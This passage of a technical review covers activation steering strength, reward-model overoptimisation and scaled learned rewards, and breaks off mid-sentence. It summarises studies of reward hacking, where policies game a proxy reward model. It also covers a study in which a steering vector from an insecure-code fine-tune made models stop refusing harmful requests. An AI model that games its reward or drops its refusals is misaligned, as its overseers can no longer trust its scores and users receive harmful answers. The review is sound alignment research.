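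A model steered this hard at every position would draw each token from the same distribution, whatever came before it, so it would produce unconnected words. Its loss levels off because its predictions no longer change as the strength increases. The proof doesn't give the strength at which this begins. As a rough guide, the final vector points within 6 degrees of v once cv is ten times as long as the rest of it.

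### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions with 12 concepts on 11 models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 with 8 billion. They used strengths up to c = 200. To check how the probabilities of individual tokens rise and fall, they plotted the eight tokens that were most likely at the highest strength. Most rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. This selection leaves out any token whose probability had peaked and faded at lower strengths.

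With steering at middle or late layers, the words that came to dominate usually fitted the concept. Steering towards joy, for example, favoured "happiness" and "ecstatic". But the dominant words generally had the most extreme values of M only when steering was at the final layer. At earlier layers, the theory correctly predicts the shape of the curves but not which words will dominate.

Gemma 3 12B labeled 32 sampled completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength to measure how often a concept appeared. The results mostly followed the predicted S-curve, though the paper describes the prediction as "more often true than false" in its fuller set of tests. Early layers gave erratic results, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and the curves for lying were less clean than those for joy.

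Some of the mismatches came from punctuation. For certain concepts and layers, a dash or full stop became the most likely next token over a range of strengths, and the model produced degenerate text with few concept words. This can't happen in the simplified model, because only target words can dominate at high strength.

Another mismatch came from the judge. Steering the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model towards evil made the measured score for that concept rise, dip and rise again. The early rise came largely from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. Giving the judge more precise instructions removed most of that rise. Under the original instructions, the judge also accepted any related word, even in a nonsensical sentence, so text that scores high on these curves may still be useless.

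The predictions about loss were more accurate. On a million tokens of web text, every model's loss followed a U-shape around zero steering strength and levelled off at large strengths.

### Where behaviours peak and text collapses

The idea of a usable range of strengths predates this theory. In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Anthropic adjusted 29 features related to social bias inside Claude 3 Sonnet and ran two tests of bias and two of capability at different strengths. It found a "sweet spot", a range within which it could steer the model successfully. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) summarises the outcome as less bias but worse performance.

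Bas and Novak looked for the best steering strengths across 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, and writing like a pirate or Marie Curie. They steered one layer of Llama 3.1 8B at strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. Since they added the unscaled difference of means, these strengths are values of c, and nearly the whole range they searched was above c = 1, the size of the learned change.

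As steering strength increased, the score for the target behaviour typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell. For most personas, the score fell overall. A minority of behaviours, mainly formatting, benefited from stronger steering. Coherence and relevance to the question declined steadily and approached zero at the highest strengths. Steering towards public figures gave the worst results, and response quality declined early.

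This inverted U and the S-curve can both describe the same model, because the two judges measured different things. Taimeskhanov and colleagues counted the presence of any related word. Bas and Novak had their judge apply a detailed description of each trait, and a string of cruel words fits the description of a cruel person poorly. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which steered a model towards seven types of question, shows an intermediate case. The target score rose with strength for all seven types, while a separate score for fluency and format fell at high strength.

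Bas and Novak also compared steering with simply asking the model to adopt the behaviour:

| Type of behaviour | Steered | Asked in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The paper suggests that steering can amplify a tendency the model already has, but cannot supply the facts needed to play Marie Curie. This is plausible, although the paper's results are not entirely consistent. In its account of the strength search, personas reach higher peaks than personality traits, but the table shows the opposite order. The quality results are clearer, with average coherence of 49.3 for steering and about 88 for prompting.

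The strength at which the model's output collapses also depends on the data used to build the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors built from more examples still worked at higher ones. Averaging more examples reduces the noise in the vector, and steering at high strength amplifies whatever noise remains.

The usable range of steering strengths can also depend on direction, so a range measured on one side of zero may not hold on the other. *Steering at the Source* (2026) pushed two models towards and away from six extreme personas. Coherence broke down earlier and more steeply when the models were moving towards the extreme than when they were moving back to neutral.

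*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same problem in a more recent model, Qwen3.6-27B. As the coefficient for uniform steering rose, the model's answers became less coherent and their cross-entropy increased. Two alternative methods that controlled the shifts in activations more tightly avoided the further increase in cross-entropy.

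The window depends on the behaviour, the layer and the data, so researchers usually find it by trial. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the largest strength that causes no obvious degeneration, then choosing the strength below it that brings out the concept most while keeping the added loss within a fixed limit. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead sets a target for coherence and searches strengths between 0 and 10, halving the interval at each step. This works if coherence falls steadily as the strength rises, but a dip and recovery could send the search into the wrong half.

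### Inputs that move the wrong way

All of these results are averages, which can hide inputs on which steering does the opposite of what the developer intended. Tan and colleagues tested for this on 40 datasets of two-option questions, using Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They measured this difference at seven strengths from c = −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. A negative slope means that the vector has the reverse of its intended effect on that question.

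In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B, mostly at c = 1. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% in individual datasets. The range of 30 to 50% sometimes quoted for this effect is therefore far too high for the behaviours that steer best.

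Part of the cause is that a vector can pick up features of the test format. Tan and colleagues balanced their data so that the desired answer was equally often A or B, and equally often Yes or No, but some vectors still worked much better when the desired answer was B, and others when it was A. In some datasets, these accidental factors explained a large part of the variation between questions, while in others most of it remained unexplained. Braun and colleagues found more reversals where the individual differences averaged into a vector pointed in many directions, so that the average represented few of them well.

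Reversal is also the clearest failure of the simplified theory. The theory gives each token a single value of M for all prompts, so it predicts that steering makes the target concept more likely on every prompt. In a real model, the layers after the steering point respond differently to the same added vector depending on the rest of the activation.

Increasing the steering strength c does not correct reversed inputs. As long as an input's response is roughly linear in c, doubling c doubles the movement in the wrong direction, so the average effect and the gap between inputs grow together. A developer who raises c because the average effect looks too weak may make the behaviour worse for a third of users' questions.

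Steering vectors carried over fairly well when Tan and colleagues added prompt instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, though on average they worked less well than on the original prompts. They carried over best between settings where the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This limitation matters because people mostly want steering for behaviour the model doesn't already show.

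### Harmful answers between two harmless strengths

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steering vector could have the same effect without changing the model's weights.

Researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same requests, without the answers, and averaged the difference in activations. Adding three times this difference to the original model's activations (c = 3) made it answer many harmful requests that had nothing to do with code. They repeated this on six models from three developers, using two standard sets of about 300 harmful requests each. They mainly measured the share of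 requests that received a harmful and coherent answer, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

On the first set, StrongREJECT, this share was below 3% for all six original models and between 11% and 58% with steering. On the second, HEx-PHI, it was below 5% without steering and between 15% and 62% with it. In all twelve comparisons, the share was higher for the steered model than for the fine-tuned model that supplied the vector.

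A control experiment suggests that the harmful answers depended on the vector's content and not only on its strength. Cao and colleagues built another vector in the same way from examples of secure code and added it at the same strength. With this vector, the model gave no harmful answers on either set, and all but one of its 613 answers were coherent.

The comparison with fine-tuning needs some caution. For the main model, Qwen3.5-27B, the comparison used the group of layers that also had the highest rate of the four groups tested on StrongREJECT, where another group's rate was only 0.3%. The paper also reports rates of 23.3% and 33.5% in different tables for what appears to be the same configuration, so gaps of ten points may mean little. Because both test sets consist of harmful requests, the results mainly show that the model stopped refusing across many subjects, and do not establish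 that it would bring up harmful ideas unprompted.

Cao and colleagues varied the strength on Qwen3.5-27B, this time adding the vectors at 16 consecutive layers. Activations accumulate from layer to layer, so each layer's vector already contains much of the change from the layers before it, and even c = 1 is a larger intervention than it would be at a single layer. The table gives the results for the 313 requests in StrongREJECT.

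| c | Harmful and coherent | Coherent, harmful or not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.3%) | 313 |
| 2 | 27 (8.6%) | at least 27 |
| 2.5 | 117 (37.4%) | at least 117 |
| 3 | 40 (12.8%) | 63 |
| 5 | 0 (0%) | 4 |

The entries marked "at least" follow from the second column, because every answer counted there had to be coherent.

Weak and very strong steering both have low rates of answers that are harmful and coherent, for opposite reasons. At c = 1, the average coherence score was 94 out of 100, and the model gave clear answers that were almost never harmful. At c = 5, the average was 4, and the outputs included near-empty text and stray formatting marks. The rate was low at c = 5 because the model had lost the ability to answer at all, not because it had started refusing again.

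At c = 3, the overall rate had fallen to a third of its peak, but 40 of the 63 coherent answers (63%) were harmful. At c = 5, only four answers were coherent. None was harmful, but with so few answers, the true rate among coherent answers could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence.

Results at lower strengths would not have predicted the peak. A straight line through the rates at c = 1 and c = 2 gives 12.8% at c = 2.5, but the measured rate was 37.4%. Testing only the two ends, c = 1 and c = 5, would have been even more misleading, since it would have found one harmful answer in 626.

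## Optimising harder against a reward model

Raising a steering coefficient adds more of the same vector, whereas optimising against a reward model keeps changing the responses that the fixed reward model has to score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that as optimisation proceeds, the policy (the model in training) writes more responses of kinds that were rare or absent in the reward model's training comparisons, and the score becomes a poor guide to the quality of those responses.

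Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, however long they get. A policy optimised against it can then produce answers far beyond the length at which longer was still better.

Best-of-n sampling has the same problem, even though the reference model writes every candidate. With n = 1,000, the chosen response typically comes from the top thousandth of proxy scores. A dataset of 2,000 comparisons contains 4,000 responses, so only about four would score that high.

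Selecting responses for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. A response that scores s above average then has an expected quality s · V/(V + E) above average, where V is the variance of quality and E the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, on average only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Under these assumptions, harder optimisation would still always help a little. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to the reward model's failures outside its training data.

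### The gold-model experiments

Measuring that fall with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, to supply the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the reference model's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

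Their curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. The formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b · log d)

Here a is the early benefit of optimisation and b is how quickly that benefit erodes. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to the reference model.

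For best-of-n, d follows from n alone. Rank all possible responses by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary response is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has rank u with density n · uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n · uⁿ⁻¹) over the chosen responses. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula introduced earlier:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The calculation assumes that no single response is likely enough to appear repeatedly. Without this assumption, the formula is an upper bound (Mroueh, 2024, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*). If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proposes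 a tighter estimate for such cases.

### Finding the peak from small n

The following example uses the best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 0.2. The last column extends the straight line in d through the results at n = 4 and n = 16.

| n | d | Gold reward | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 1.22 | 1.43 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.64 |
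| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.02 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0.00 | 3.06 |

The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, which corresponds to n of about 1,400. The straight line has no peak, so a developer who relied on it would keep raising n.

Knowing the right formula helps, but the peak is still hard to locate from scores at small n. If the score at n = 4 is 0.02 too high and the score at n = 16 is 0.02 too low, the fitted curve peaks near n = 140. If the errors are reversed, it peaks near n = 950,000.

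Gao and colleagues did make a successful forecast of this kind. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Evidence that a formula holds outside the range used to choose it is rare. The extrapolation was modest, however, because the formula depends on d, and multiplying n by 60 increased d by only about 30%.

The parameters have different meanings in the two formulas. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so with a = 1 and b = 0.2 it would peak at d = 55. Raising a/b from 5 to 5.5 would move the peak to d = 90, so a small error in the fit can cause a large error in the predicted peak.

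Both curves are also averages over many prompts. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

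### What moves the peak

Larger proxy models gave higher peaks and slower declines. In the best-of-n experiments, the coefficients a and b both changed smoothly with the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep coefficient a fixed and let only b vary.

More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. The effect of data was less regular than the effect of model size, so Gao and colleagues offered no formula for it.

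Gold scores for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

Adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but didn't measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. The penalty acted much like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

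Developers can also collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model during optimisation. If a and b stay constant and the distances covered in each round add up, k rounds increase the final gold reward by b · d · log k. With b = 0.2, four rounds would add 0.28 per unit of d. Gao and colleagues derived this gain from their formula but did not test it. The gain cannot keep growing indefinitely, because many rounds would require very short distances, where the formula fails.

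### The same decline without a separate reward model

DPO trains no separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method, they tried seven values of β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and trained a new model at each value rather than multiplying a finished model's implicit reward. In place of the gold reward, they used the summaries' win rate against those in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

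As the models moved further from the reference model, the win rate rose, peaked and fell. Runs with weak penalties often did best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model's win rate declined almost immediately, while the largest model's showed little or no decline with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as their formula. Their best-of-n formula is also a quadratic in d, so the results do not show whether to use the reinforcement learning formula or the best-of-n formula to extrapolate beyond the data.

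Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that appear in none of the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which the reference model gives with equal probability. Annotators compare only the first two and prefer each equally often. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of those two have changed relative to each other, so it is at its minimum whenever those probabilities are equal. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% minimise the loss, but so do 10%, 10% and 80%, so the data don't limit how much probability the model gives to the third response.

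In a small simulated task with one preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. A language model has vastly more possible responses outside its data than this task does, but training usually starts from a model that already gives most of them very little probability.

### Rare errors and KL limits

A KL limit keeps the policy close to the responses that annotators compared, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the protection this offers can fail completely. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

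Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t ≥ 1. Under the reference model, errors above 1,000 occur with probability one in a billion. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses, and otherwise matches the reference model, raises the average proxy reward by about 1.5 at a KL divergence of 0.013. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses raises it by 15 at a KL divergence of 0.0003. Average true utility barely changes if it is light-tailed, because almost every response is the same as before.

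When rewards are light-tailed, a small KL divergence permits only a small gain in average reward. For example, if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a KL divergence of 0.0003 can raise the average reward by at most 0.02.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely make both the proxy reward and the KL divergence large. Best-of-n cannot produce such a policy at ordinary values of n, because it makes a response at most n times as likely, whereas the first policy in the example makes some responses a million times as likely.

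Light-tailed errors in a reward model are not enough to make harder optimisation safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise true utility without limit if utility is unbounded and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They also describe light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of utility but occur only in responses whose utility is within one standard deviation of the average. The highest proxy scores then go almost entirely to these middling responses. The paper gives their average utility in the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because responses at the top of the middling range need the smallest error to reach a given score. With either value, further optimisation stops producing better responses.

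The paper's evidence on real reward models is moderately reassuring. A reward model based on Pythia 1.4B scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the Starling 7B reward model scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous.

Samples of this size give little information about scores that occur once in a billion responses, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and was extraordinarily unlikely under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find worse cases. If these models do have light tails, something else must explain the declines that Gao and colleagues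 observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest dependence between error and utility.

One remedy is to limit Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average probability ratio between the new policy and the reference model. It rises from 6.9 to 18.4 between the two policies in the example above, while KL divergence falls. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the reward gain finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties also kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. However, a finite gain in proxy reward can still consist entirely of error.

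### How much optimisation M labels can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the formula for data that Gao and colleagues lacked. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K. A fraction p of responses is relevant to any given prompt, which represents how far comparisons made for one prompt help with others. The average gain in gold reward over the reference model is then at most

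σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit that K places on the gain in reward follows from a standard inequality between averages under two distributions. If rewards are normally distributed with variance σ², the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K).

M limits the achievable reward because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. At best, a policy can choose the highest-reward response among the relevant ones compared, of which there are at most 2pM on average. The expected maximum of N normal rewards exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log N), which has the same form as the bound.

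Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to this limit. Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses takes no more than M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. Choosing the highest-ranked relevant response within the KL budget achieves a gain of the same order as the limit, and for large budgets the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about √2 of it. With noisy labels, the results have the same form but different constants.

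The limit rises very slowly with more data. With p = 1, it is 5.2σ for 300,000 comparisons and 5.6σ for 3 million. Doubling the limit from 5.2σ would take about 6 × 10²² comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows in proportion to log(pM), but this doesn't determine the budget's size. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper bound stops rising at K = 13.3, which corresponds to best-of-n with n near 1.6 million. The theorem's guarantee stops rising at K = 6.7, or n near 2,100. A developer can't measure p directly, and if it is 0.001, the upper bound stops rising at K = 6.4 and the guarantee no longer applies.

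The theorem also sets a limit on what a well-chosen proxy can achieve, but it can't be used to predict how a poor one fails. The proxy in the proof is the expected gold reward given the labels, so optimising it too hard wastes KL budget without lowering the expected gold reward. Trained reward models lack that property, and the gold score of a policy optimised against one can fall well before the limit.

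To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons in all. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

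For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The √(log M) fits explained 98.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97.2% for the largest. Reweighting the sampled responses by the exponential of the proxy reward, as an idealised form of reinforcement learning, gave similar results.

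The exact formula is less certain than it looks from these figures. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variance, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √(log M). Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The choice of formula matters beyond the tested range. If both lines match at the ends of that range, going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would increase the gain since M = 600 by 59% under √(log M) and by 74% under log M.

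The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so it shows the value of covering more prompts. More labels on the same prompts might help less. The gold scores were not normally distributed for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend strictly on normality. They did not train a policy or use human labels.

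### Hedging against the peak

A developer with some gold scores can estimate the peak directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes HedgeTune, a method for best-of-n and two related procedures. It takes a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores and converts the proxy scores to ranks u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n chooses rank u with density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so the same set gives an estimate of the average gold reward at any n. HedgeTune then solves for the n at which this average stops rising.

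For example, suppose the gold reward equals u, a response's proxy rank scaled from 0 to 1, except in the top 1% of ranks, where the proxy is badly wrong and the gold reward is zero. With best-of-n sampling, the average gold reward is 0.49 at n = 1, peaks at 0.81 when n is 9 or 10, and falls to 0.36 at n = 100. Errors on 1% of responses are therefore enough to make selecting from 100 responses worse than not selecting at all.

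HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and chooses among them with probabilities proportional to exp(λ · proxy reward). At λ = 0 every response is equally likely to be chosen, and at very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. The developer can keep n fixed and lower λ to rely less on the proxy. Another variant, best-of-Poisson, picks the number of responses at random and closely approximates the solution of the KL-penalised objective.

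In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between proxy and gold scores for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Soft best-of-n with a tuned λ produced about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. With trained proxies, tuning λ found the peak in gold reward when there was one. When the proxy always conflicted with the gold reward, the best setting was the reference model.

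The method needs gold scores where the proxy is most likely to fail. In the example above, 100 responses chosen at random have a 37% chance of including none from the top 1%, and HedgeTune would then identify no point at which to stop raising n. Deliberately sampling high-ranking responses would help. For their trained proxies, Khalaf and colleagues had gold scores for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in total. A reward model can supply that many scores cheaply, but human annotators could not.

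They also state a theorem that the average gold reward has at most one turning point as n rises, for any bounded, non-negative gold reward. The theorem needs a further condition. Suppose the gold reward is 0 for ranks below 0.5, 1 from 0.5 to 0.95, 0 from 0.95 to 0.9995, and 1 above that. Its average is 0.45 at n = 1, 0.74 at n = 5, 0.05 at n = 100 and 0.99 at n = 10,000, so it turns at least twice. The average does have a single peak if the gold reward rises and then falls once as rank increases. The riddle about the sponge did not follow that pattern, so a search that stops at the first peak may miss a later peak or a later fall.

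### When the gold reward is also a model

None of the gold rewards in these experiments came from people judging the optimised responses. Someone could fairly object that the experiments measure how one model's scores differ from another's, not how quality declines.

The gold-model design is still enough to show that overoptimisation occurs. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score was the truth by construction and the labels were perfectly consistent with it, but optimising against the proxies eventually lowered the gold score. Human labels are noisier and depend on more than a single score, so there is little reason to expect proxies trained on them to avoid the same problem.

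The objection is much stronger when these curves are used to forecast the point at which people would rate quality highest. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. For example, if the gold model and the proxy both score long answers too highly, the gold score can keep rising after people would have noticed a decline. The error could also go the other way if the gold model gives low scores to good responses that are unlike its training data.

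Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes as a stand-in for preferences. The model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They do not take this agreement on ordinary text as evidence that the model reliably judges stories from an optimised policy.

They used its labels to train smaller judges, some of which reasoned in writing before choosing a story while others answered immediately. Reasoning judges of every size were more accurate on the fixed set of stories. But new policies trained on the immediate-answer judges' preferences reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the written reasoning may not be the cause.

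The ranking could also change with the length of training. With one trained reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with the original, less accurate version of the judge was rated 542. A limited follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive overall, so the advantage of the immediate-answer judges may depend on which model supplies the gold reward.

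## Giving a learned reward more weight than it was trained with

A trained model and its reference model together define an implicit reward, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for a text. If a developer multiplies this reward by c and leaves the KL penalty unchanged, a short calculation gives an exact formula for the ideal model. Researchers have used the formula to combine the two models' outputs during generation and to train a new model towards the combination.

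### The ideal model at weight c

Distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities, offers a simple derivation. Call the student π, the teacher q and the reference model π_ref. Matching the teacher means minimising KL(π ‖ q), the average of log π − log q over texts the student writes. Adding and subtracting log π_ref turns this into maximising

average log(q/π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

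Plain distillation therefore gives the implicit reward and the KL penalty equal weight. Multiplying the reward by c and collecting terms gives

−average log(π / (qᶜ · π_ref¹⁻ᶜ))

This is largest when π is proportional to the expression below it, so the ideal model is

p_c ∝ qᶜ · π_ref¹⁻ᶜ

This is the earlier formula for scaling DPO's implicit reward, with any teacher in place of the DPO-trained model. When c is greater than 1, the reference model's exponent is negative, so a text gets more weight for being unlikely under the reference model.

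In the following example, the model has three possible next tokens.

| c | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 (teacher) | 40% | 58% | 2% |
| 1.25 | 32% | 64% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 67% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 13% | 64% | 23% |
| 3 | 1% | 21% | 78% |

Training made B about twice as likely and C twenty times as likely. B's probability peaks near c = 1.7, and C becomes more likely than B at about c = 2.4. As c grows, the probability of the token with the largest ratio approaches 1, however rare that token was. The same happens to the token with the highest M in the simplified theory of steering.

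The result also depends on small probabilities that data barely constrain. If the reference model had given C 0.01% instead of 0.1%, nothing would change at c = 1, but C's share at c = 2 would be 75% instead of 23%. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a million, and the log-ratio for that token is too high by 13.8. The squared error averaged over the teacher's tokens is only about 0.0002, but if the other log-ratios are equal, the token gets half the probability at c = 2.

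A rising reward does not show that this is happening. *DreOPD* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to image generators and proves that, if the teacher is the exact optimum for some reward, the average of that reward can only rise with c. This result holds for the learned reward even if actual quality falls.

### Combining two models as they write

Developers normally choose the strength of the KL penalty by training several models and comparing them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, point out that one trained model is enough in principle, because the ideal model at penalty β/c is p_c. In their method, the trained model and the reference model both read the text so far and produce a raw score for every possible next token. A program computes

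c · (trained model's score) + (1 − c) · (reference model's score)

for each token, converts the results to probabilities, draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Running two models roughly doubles the time and memory needed. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids that cost at run time by training a single model towards the mixture.

The procedure is an approximation because the exact formula applies to whole responses, while the program normalises one token at a time. Suppose the two models agree about everything that follows token A. After token B, the reference model gives two continuations probabilities of 99% and 1%, while the trained model gives them 90% and 10%. The exact formula multiplies B's weight by the sum of qᶜ · π_ref¹⁻ᶜ over its continuations, a factor that the token-by-token method leaves out. This factor is 0.98 at c = 0.5, 1 at c = 1, 1.8 at c =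 2 and 10.7 at c = 3.

Liu and colleagues checked the approximation by retraining a summarisation model at several penalties, equivalent to c from 0.5 to 10. They used PaLM 2, a larger Google model, to compare summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts. The retrained and combined models had similar win rates, even above c = 1, and with both methods some extrapolation improved on the original model. A second measure was how often a model gave the higher probability per token to the summary that people had preferred. On this measure, the two methods' results diverged as c increased. Similar win rates are therefore not enough to conclude that the combined model behaves like the retrained one in other respects.

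Their other experiments show what can go wrong at high c:

- A model trained to rewrite arguments without adding claims invented less at c = 2, but at c = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray text.
- The chat model Zephyr 7B refused to explain how to make a fake credit card at c = 1. At c = 10 it still objected, but its words ran together.
- When the reward depended only on a summary's length, the reward rose with c while PaLM 2's rating of the summaries fell.

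More weight did not always help, even before the text broke down. On MT-Bench, a set of questions graded by GPT-4, Zephyr was already close to its best score at c = 1. A version retrained at the equivalent of c = 0.5 scored almost the same, 7.23 against 7.37, and kept more of its ability in mathematics.

### Weights for several rewards

Liu and colleagues extend the formula to several rewards, each used to train a separate model from the same reference model. With two rewards it becomes

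p ∝ π₁^c₁ · π₂^c₂ · π_ref^(1 − c₁ − c₂)

The three exponents always add up to 1. When none is negative, the mixture is a weighted geometric average of the models. A negative exponent makes the mixture favour text to which the corresponding model gives low probability.

A developer can leave the range without setting any single coefficient above 1. With c₁ = c₂ = 1, each reward has the weight it had in training, but the reference model's exponent is −1. If a token has a probability of 1% under the reference model and 10% under each trained model, the mixture gives it a probability of 55%. If both rewards favour long answers, for instance, these weights count that preference twice. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 remove the reference model from the formula, but they still extrapolate past the first model, along the line from the second.

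### Training a student past its teacher

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities supply feedback on every token. *ErrOPD* (2026) writes the credit for a sampled token, with reward weight c, as

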